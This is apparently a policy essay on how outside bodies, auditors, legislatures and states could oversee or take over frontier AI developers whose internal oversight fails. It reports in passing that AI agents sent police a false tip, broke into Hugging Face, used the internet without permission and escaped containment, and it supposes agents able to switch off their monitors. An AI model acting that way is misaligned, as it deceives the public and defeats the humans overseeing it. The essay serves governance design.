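It is also unclear what the task force would do about a company that missed one. In early October, El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the task force a role in enforcing the pledge. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to VandeHei and Allen's *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (2026), the task force responded that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". The Accord's four layers contain no such duty.

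The companies also promised to meet regularly and agree on safety standards, but competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to pace AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### If the board committee fails

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer's agents can switch off the software that monitors them. The auditor tells the internal team and then the board committee, as the Accord intends. But the committee's chair owes the seat to the chief executive, who wants to release a model that month, and the committee files the report without acting on it. The Accord's process ends there, because the companies haven't promised that the committee will respond to a serious finding in any particular way, or that anyone will step in if it does nothing.

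Anthropic's trustees could replace the directors they elect, if they heard about the report. At OpenAI, most of the Foundation's board would be judging its own members. Musk could replace a SpaceX committee that gave him trouble.

The Accord neither allows nor forbids the auditor to warn anyone outside, so it depends on the contract. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Reuters saw one contract that lets a developer block publication of confidential information. California's whistleblower protections probably wouldn't protect the auditor, since they cover a developer's own staff.

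Since 1995, section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act has given financial auditors a way to bypass a board that fails to act. An auditor who finds a serious illegal act at a listed company, and sees that the board isn't dealing with it, must send the board a formal report. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, and to show the auditor that it has done so. If it doesn't, the auditor has one more business day to give the SEC the report. Investors and the company can't sue the auditor over what the report contains.

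An AI developer could add a similar clause to its auditor's contract this month. The clause could let the auditor send a serious finding to a named outsider if the committee had not answered it within, say, two days. At Anthropic the outsider could be the trust, and at OpenAI it could be the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SpaceX would need to name a public body such as CAISI, the government's testing centre, because nobody inside the company outranks Musk.

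Some officials seem open to the idea. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, suggested that auditors could report to boards while the government keeps the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. But officials would need to learn of a finding before they could verify it.

The auditor may also miss the problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit it, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the biggest risks. Her company sells audits and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the Accord does permit both practices.

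### What outside evaluators can do now

On 12 September, before the Accord, Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Sam Altman also said he would welcome evaluators inside OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). More than 200 researchers then signed a letter setting minimum conditions, including control over their own findings and protection from retaliation.

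Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators, but two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were privately negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies worried that evaluators would pass trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic responded that this account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

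Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had begun work inside the company. Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, desks and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged papers or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

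METR soon contradicted Anthropic publicly. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published two reports based on 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report understated how much the company's work was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

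Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public had to trust METR's judgment without seeing that evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but citing it was also convenient for a company about to sell shares.

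METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though developers give it access to models and free use of them. Commercial auditors normally bill the company they examine. Not charging a fee removes one kind of dependence, but an evaluator still needs the company to give it access again. METR and Redwood Research acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators influenced what they included and cut when they wrote about the Hugging Face break-in.

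SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to refuse the job. The post appeared a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the November reports weaken its claim that METR can't be independent. Gyges's other objection still holds, because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

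No outside evaluator is known to have the right to stop a release at Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns the day before the Accord, but that was the company's own decision. An evaluator who disagreed with a release could publish an objection and hope that customers, directors or the state acted on it.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, a Houston energy company, from the mid-1980s until Enron collapsed in 2001. The firm's auditors had permanent offices in Enron's building. For 2000, Enron paid the firm $52 million, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work.

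Enron had roughly the structure that the Accord calls for, with an internal audit function (outsourced for a time to Andersen), an external auditor (also Andersen) and a board audit committee. According to a Senate investigation, Andersen's lead partner, David Duncan, told the committee in February 1999 that some of the company's accounting pushed the limits. The committee did not challenge the accounting, and Andersen kept approving the accounts.

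Carl Bass, one of Andersen's own accounting specialists, objected to several of Enron's deals. Enron complained about him, and Andersen removed him from the Enron account in March 2001. When the SEC began asking questions that October, Duncan's team shredded Enron documents for about two weeks. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but the ruling came too late to save the firm, which had once employed 85,000 people.

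The shredding is especially relevant to a handover because whoever takes over a failed company needs an informed witness with complete records, and Andersen had become a suspect. An AI auditor's contract should therefore require it to deposit its working papers where neither it nor its client can access them alone. The contract should also stop the client from choosing which of the auditor's staff work on its audit, since Enron had its best critic at Andersen removed by complaining.

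METR refuses fees, so it avoids Andersen's most obvious conflict of interest. Faculty, another evaluator that Anthropic has chosen, is closer to Andersen's position because it belongs to Accenture, which sells services built on Claude. Faculty may do excellent work, but Accenture would lose business if a bad report made customers abandon Claude.

### A FINRA for AI

American brokers have a much stronger form of industry oversight. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that regulates more than 3,000 brokerages under the SEC's supervision. Federal law requires nearly every brokerage that deals with the public to join, so firms can't opt out of its rules as they could with a voluntary pledge.

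FINRA's staff draft a rule, its board approves it, and the SEC asks for public comments before accepting or rejecting it. Members must obey the approved rule. FINRA examines every firm at least once every four years, and riskier ones more often. Between examinations, it can demand documents and testimony. When it finds a serious breach, its lawyers bring a case before a hearing panel, which can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. An expelled firm can no longer trade with the public, but it can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

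FINRA's record is mixed. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his enormous fraud. FINRA said it had no jurisdiction over the advisory business where the fraud took place, which suggests that an industry body can miss misconduct outside its scope.

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains how Congress could copy the FINRA model, an idea Thomas first suggested in April. Google proposed a version in June, and in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he wanted one running by the end of the year. Bloomberg then reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write, for a body that would report to the SEC.

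| | FINRA | Thomas's body for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Nearly all brokerages that deal with the public | Developers of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations; foreign firms obey without a vote |
| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from the industry | Independent governors outnumber the industry's by two or three |
| Supervisor | SEC | An agency built around CAISSI's testers |
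| Rules | The SEC approves them and can change them | The same, and the supervisor writes its own if the body fails to |
| Strongest sanctions | Expulsion, with an appeal to the SEC | Suspensions and large fines, which the supervisor imposes |
| Money | Mostly members' fees | A levy on computing providers |

This body's examiners would review models throughout their lives rather than only before release, including models that a developer uses only internally. Each company would also have a safety officer who could report directly to the body's board if the company's own directors ignored a warning. The Accord doesn't provide for such a contact.

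Thomas expects competitors to want strict enforcement against one another. That seems right when a rule burdens some of them more than others, but it is less convincing when they all have the same fault, and METR has documented escapes at all the major AI companies. The levy has a similar weakness. Thomas wants it to reduce any one developer's financial influence, but Google and SpaceX both develop models and supply computers to other developers.

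An emergency would also expose a legal problem. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably can't expel a firm through its fast-track procedure before the SEC has reviewed the decision. The Constitution limits how much government power a private body may use without supervision, and a brokerage shut out of the market could be ruined before its appeal was heard. Thomas avoids this problem by leaving suspensions to the supervisor. But the president could dismiss the supervisor's head, so the body would depend on politicians when it most needed to be independent of them.

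The full version needs a law, and by October Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation. Thomas thinks the president could start a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies' joint safety work from antitrust suits. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the body's standards.

### Ball's opt-in plan

Dean Ball, a policy writer who soon afterwards served briefly in the Trump White House, proposed a gentler scheme in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. Developers could choose one and submit to yearly audits. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm its customers caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

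Competition would let the bodies try different standards, and better standards could spread without a vote in Congress. Developers would also be tempted to pick the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke the licence of a body that ignored violations, and its clients would then presumably lose their protection. That would give developers a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

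The reward, protection against suits over customers' misuse, doesn't fit an oversight failure very well. It would have been irrelevant when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened during OpenAI's own test, with no customer involved. A developer that expected its main danger to come from inside the laboratory would give up little by staying out or losing its certificate, whereas FINRA's members can't opt out.

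### Expertise without the power to take over

Private bodies have an advantage over government agencies in hiring. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which Congress is unlikely to let an agency pay. Evaluators who already work inside the developer can also examine a suspicious log the same afternoon, while the European Commission waited weeks for written answers. Private bodies are also freer to publish. METR released a finding that was awkward for Anthropic a few months after the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

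| Test | Auditor under the Accord | METR at Anthropic | FINRA-style body | Ball's private bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Only what the contract gives | The same | Strong, if Congress creates it | Only over certificates |
| Working control | None | Can look but not stop anything | Examines; the supervisor can suspend a model | Can withdraw a certificate |
| Competence | Depends on whom the company hires | High, but only six people | Could match the industry's | Would vary between bodies |
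| Independence | The company chooses it | Takes no fee but needs access | Good if independent governors hold the majority | Developers choose their own overseer |
| Review and end date | Whatever the contract provides | Anthropic can end the arrangement | Appeals up to a federal court | The government renews or revokes licences |

None of the four could appoint a new chief executive or tell an engineer whose orders to follow. But industry money can pay for that kind of takeover. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation, a nonprofit funded by brokerages, can ask a federal judge to put a failing brokerage under a trustee, and the judge appoints the person the corporation selects. A judge put Lehman Brothers' American brokerage under such a trustee on 19 September 2008, four days after the parent company filed for bankruptcy.

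Thomas's plan has no equivalent, and adding one would be sensible. Financial trouble triggers the brokers' version, so one for AI developers would need other triggers, such as a board without a quorum or a committee that has ignored an auditor's serious finding. The industry body could keep a list of people ready to serve, and a judge would still make the appointment.

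## What legislatures can do and how fast

Legislatures rarely run an organisation themselves, but they decide who else can, and making that decision can take longer than the emergency lasts. A judge could put Lehman's brokerage under a trustee within four days because Congress had created that role in 1970. No legislature has passed an equivalent law for AI developers.

### Hearings, money, new powers and bans

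Hearings are the quickest tool, because a committee can call executives to testify within days and subpoena their documents. Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259–173 or more in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. It isn't settled which committee would hold the hearings. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

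A hearing can expose a failure but can't stop a training run, and a determined witness can delay testifying for a long time. Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, received a House subpoena in April 2019 but did not testify until June 2021. A company that needs customers and investors will usually comply sooner.

Congress can also pay for an overseer. In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft bill that would give the government's AI testing centre, then called CAISI, $300 million over three years. Per year, that is about ten times its current budget. Because spending bills have deadlines, legislators attach other proposals that couldn't pass alone, though this doesn't always work. Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) describes two failed attempts in 2025 to block state AI laws this way, one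 through the budget and one through the defence bill.

Creating a new power or banning something outright requires a statute. President Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation by October, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, an AI law would need the votes of about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### How long a statute takes

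| Event | Statute | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| Enron's bankruptcy, 2 December 2001 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act, 30 July 2002 | 240 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Patriot Act, 26 October 2001 | 45 |
| Lehman's bankruptcy, 15 September 2008 | Bank rescue act, 3 October 2008 | 18 |
| Lehman's bankruptcy | Power to take over large non-bank financial companies, 21 July 2010 | 674 |
| Takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 6 September 2008 | Law allowing it, 30 July 2008 | 38 days *before* the event |

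Enron's collapse alone might not have produced the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which tightened the rules for company accounts and auditors. The reforms were moving slowly until WorldCom, a telephone company, admitted to a huge accounting fraud in June 2002. President Bush signed the act 35 days later. It created a new regulator for auditors, but the regulator's first chairman resigned before it had started work. The Securities and Exchange Commission declared the regulator ready 269 days after the signing and 509 days after Enron filed for bankruptcy.

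Congress passed the 2008 financial rescue in 18 days, but in moving that fast it gave up some of its say over how the money was used. In a three-page proposal, the Treasury first asked for $700 billion and for its decisions to be exempt from court review. Congress added an inspector general and an oversight panel. The House still voted the bill down, share prices plunged, and the bill passed four days later. The Treasury had said it would buy bad mortgage assets, but within two weeks of the signing it had largely dropped that plan and was buying shares in banks instead, which probably worked better.

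Much of the legislation used to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was already written when the crisis came, because Congress had been arguing over drafts for years. Hank Paulson, the Treasury secretary, told senators that if markets knew he had the powers in the bill, he might never have to use them. He did have to use them, and they were already law on the weekend he needed them.

The obvious lesson is to grant powers in advance. It holds up fairly well, with two complications.

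Governments don't always use the emergency powers they have prepared. The 2010 law lets the Treasury secretary ask a federal judge to approve the takeover of a failing financial company, and if the judge hasn't ruled within 24 hours, the takeover goes ahead. Nobody had used this power by the end of 2025, which may just mean that no company had needed it. The Swiss case is more worrying, because in 2023 Switzerland had a procedure for winding up Credit Suisse, but the government wrote emergency rules over a few days to push through a merger instead. Officials may avoid a prepared power if they fear that using it will start a panic.

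Governments can also use a broad power for more than the law allows. One section of the Patriot Act widened the FBI's access to business records. From 2006, a secret court let the government use that section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public found out in 2013, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the section had never allowed bulk collection. The section had an end date, but Congress kept extending it, at first without most voters knowing how the government was using it. So an end date isn't much protection if the orders are secret.

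As of 5 December 2026, 137 days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in, Congress had not yet passed a law in response.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

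New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and higher for repeat offenders. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028.

None of the three lets a state official replace a developer's managers or halt its work on the official's own authority. New York put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which closed Signature Bank on a Sunday in March 2023 and handed it to a federal receiver, but the department has no comparable power over an AI company.

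Legislators have tried to pass stricter laws. California's SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. This is the closest any state has come to requiring working control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, across the states, the strictest bills failed and the ones that became law mostly mirror what companies already did.

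A state may therefore know that a developer is ignoring its own framework and still have to sue. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

### The federal proposals

The two biggest developers published plans within eight days of each other in June 2026, just before the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. ARI published its blueprint later that summer, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their ban in September.

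| | Emergency power | Who holds it | When it ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | Nobody | – | Company proposal |
| Anthropic | An option to restrict models temporarily | An agency it doesn't name | After a set period, unless a court upholds the restriction | Company proposal |
| ARI | Halt development, internal use or release; recall a model | Senior officials, in offices Congress would choose | After 72 hours, unless the government goes to court | Advocacy group's proposal |
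| Sanders–Casar | Immediate pause; orders to disconnect or disable systems | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Pause ends once the department is staffed and has rules; the ban is permanent | In committee in November |

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the government's testing centre to evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release, and the developer could release the model if the centre missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that the centre has enough staff to keep up. The plan would also require companies to report serious incidents "involving deployed models". OpenAI published it about a week after its staff first noticed agents using the internet without permission. Those agents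 were under test, so a lawyer could argue that they weren't deployed and that the incident wouldn't have to be reported.

OpenAI's plan would give the evaluator no veto, so a developer whose oversight had failed would still decide whether to release its models. However, an evaluator without a veto is harder for a president to misuse, and the plan also calls for outside assessors to examine powerful models used internally.

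Anthropic (2026) takes the opposite view on blocking in its Advanced AI Framework, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Under the options it offers lawmakers, an agency could ban further releases or restrict existing models if a developer skipped its evaluations, hired an unqualified evaluator, denied the evaluator time or access, or received a finding of significant catastrophic risk. One suggested safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the danger. That would have prevented an order based on a competitor's tip, like the one in June, but it would also leave the agency waiting for an evaluator's report while AI agents escaped. The listed remedies deal with releasing and using models, so none clearly stops a training run.

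ARI's blueprint comes closest to a usable emergency power. Its halt would cover training, and once the government asked a court to extend the order, the halt would stay in force until the judge ruled or a fixed period ran out. To extend it, the judge would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The blueprint does not specify which officials could sign the order. If Congress chose the commerce secretary, the president could dismiss the official holding this power at any time.

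The Sanders–Casar bill would stop the most work. According to The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026), the pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations or more, a tenth of ARI's threshold. Nobody would have to detect a failure first, which is an advantage when the developer's own staff have stopped looking for one. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill.

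The weak part of the pause is its end date. A Senate that refused to confirm a secretary could prolong it for years, and a president who wanted to end it could rush out minimal rules. The auditors' regulator took 269 days to get ready, even with a statutory deadline of 270 days.

The bill's definitions would also complicate a handover. Schlangen (2026) notes in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models already have. A receiver who took over a developer would possess its models, so the bill would need an exception for successors. A company that broke the law would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty" in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. That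 means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The threat would frighten directors, but carrying it out would disperse the staff, as would Delaware's revoking the company's charter.

Every bill now before Congress lapses when the next Congress meets on 3 January. Casar told an interviewer in November that he wants a "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it. The FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte and Trahan, probably has the best prospects. Their June draft relied on audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million a day, and its audit rules would have expired after three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

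None of these plans provides a temporary manager for a developer whose board has collapsed.

### Whether federal law should override the states

Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, which is called preemption. So far, states have done the most to hold developers accountable from outside, so preemption would determine who is left to take over when a developer's internal oversight fails.

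In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year block on state AI laws. That December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. Most lawyers doubt that an executive order can block state laws when Congress has declined to. In March the White House asked Congress for a statute instead, according to Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* found key parts of the order's plan stalled in May.

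Companies have a decent case for one national rule. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, complained at a December panel that states define AI products differently and that the cost hurts small firms most (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The risk of conflicting orders in an emergency is a better argument. If California ordered a developer to halt its agents while Texas ordered it to preserve them as evidence, an engineer could not obey both lawful orders. FTX's new chief executive and a Bahamian regulator had a similar dispute over the company's assets.

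Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. But he objected to the FRONTIER Act's three-year freeze on state rules, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the worst outcome would be for Congress to block state laws before the federal system works, which would create a control gap by statute.

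How much state law a federal act would displace depends on its wording. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would preserve laws that apply to everyone, so California's suit against OpenAI, which rests on consumer protection and nuisance law, could probably continue, and Delaware courts could probably still decide who sits on a board. Illinois's audit requirements look more likely to be displaced. In November Trahan proposed a federal "floor" instead, under which stricter state laws would survive. Anthropic and ARI would allow preemption only where the federal rule is at least as strong, while OpenAI would override state laws on the same frontier risks once its federal framework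 was in place.

The danger of contradictory orders justifies giving one federal official the final say over an emergency halt, but not abolishing state reports, audits and lawsuits. These don't conflict with a halt, and they may be the only checks left if that official won't act.

### What a prepared statute would need

- **A trigger that outsiders can check.** Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had the powers and the evidence but no fixed point at which they had to act. A board without a quorum would be a good trigger, as would an escape that the developer hasn't contained within a day.
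- **A named official and a named deputy.** The government's AI testing centre lost two directors between April and July 2026. A power that belongs to an empty chair is no use on a Saturday.
- **Authority over training and internal use.** OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a test, so a power limited to products would have missed them.
- **A temporary manager, with money for the payroll.** Nobody in government could replace FTX's founder when the exchange failed.
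- **Duties on suppliers and protection for staff.** OpenAI's directors had the votes in 2023, but Microsoft had the computers. Cloud companies should have to follow the manager's orders, and an engineer who obeys in good faith shouldn't have to fear a lawsuit.
- **An exception for the people who can fix the fault.** The June order made Anthropic's foreign employees subject to the same licence requirement as everyone else.
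- **A short limit that only a judge can extend, and no profit for the government.** Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still under their conservator 17 years later.
- **A public record of every order, with secret details removed.** The phone records programme ran for seven years under a reading of the law that the public had never seen.
- **State powers that last until the federal ones work.** Preemption should begin only after the official has halted a real training run in a drill, at every developer the law covers.
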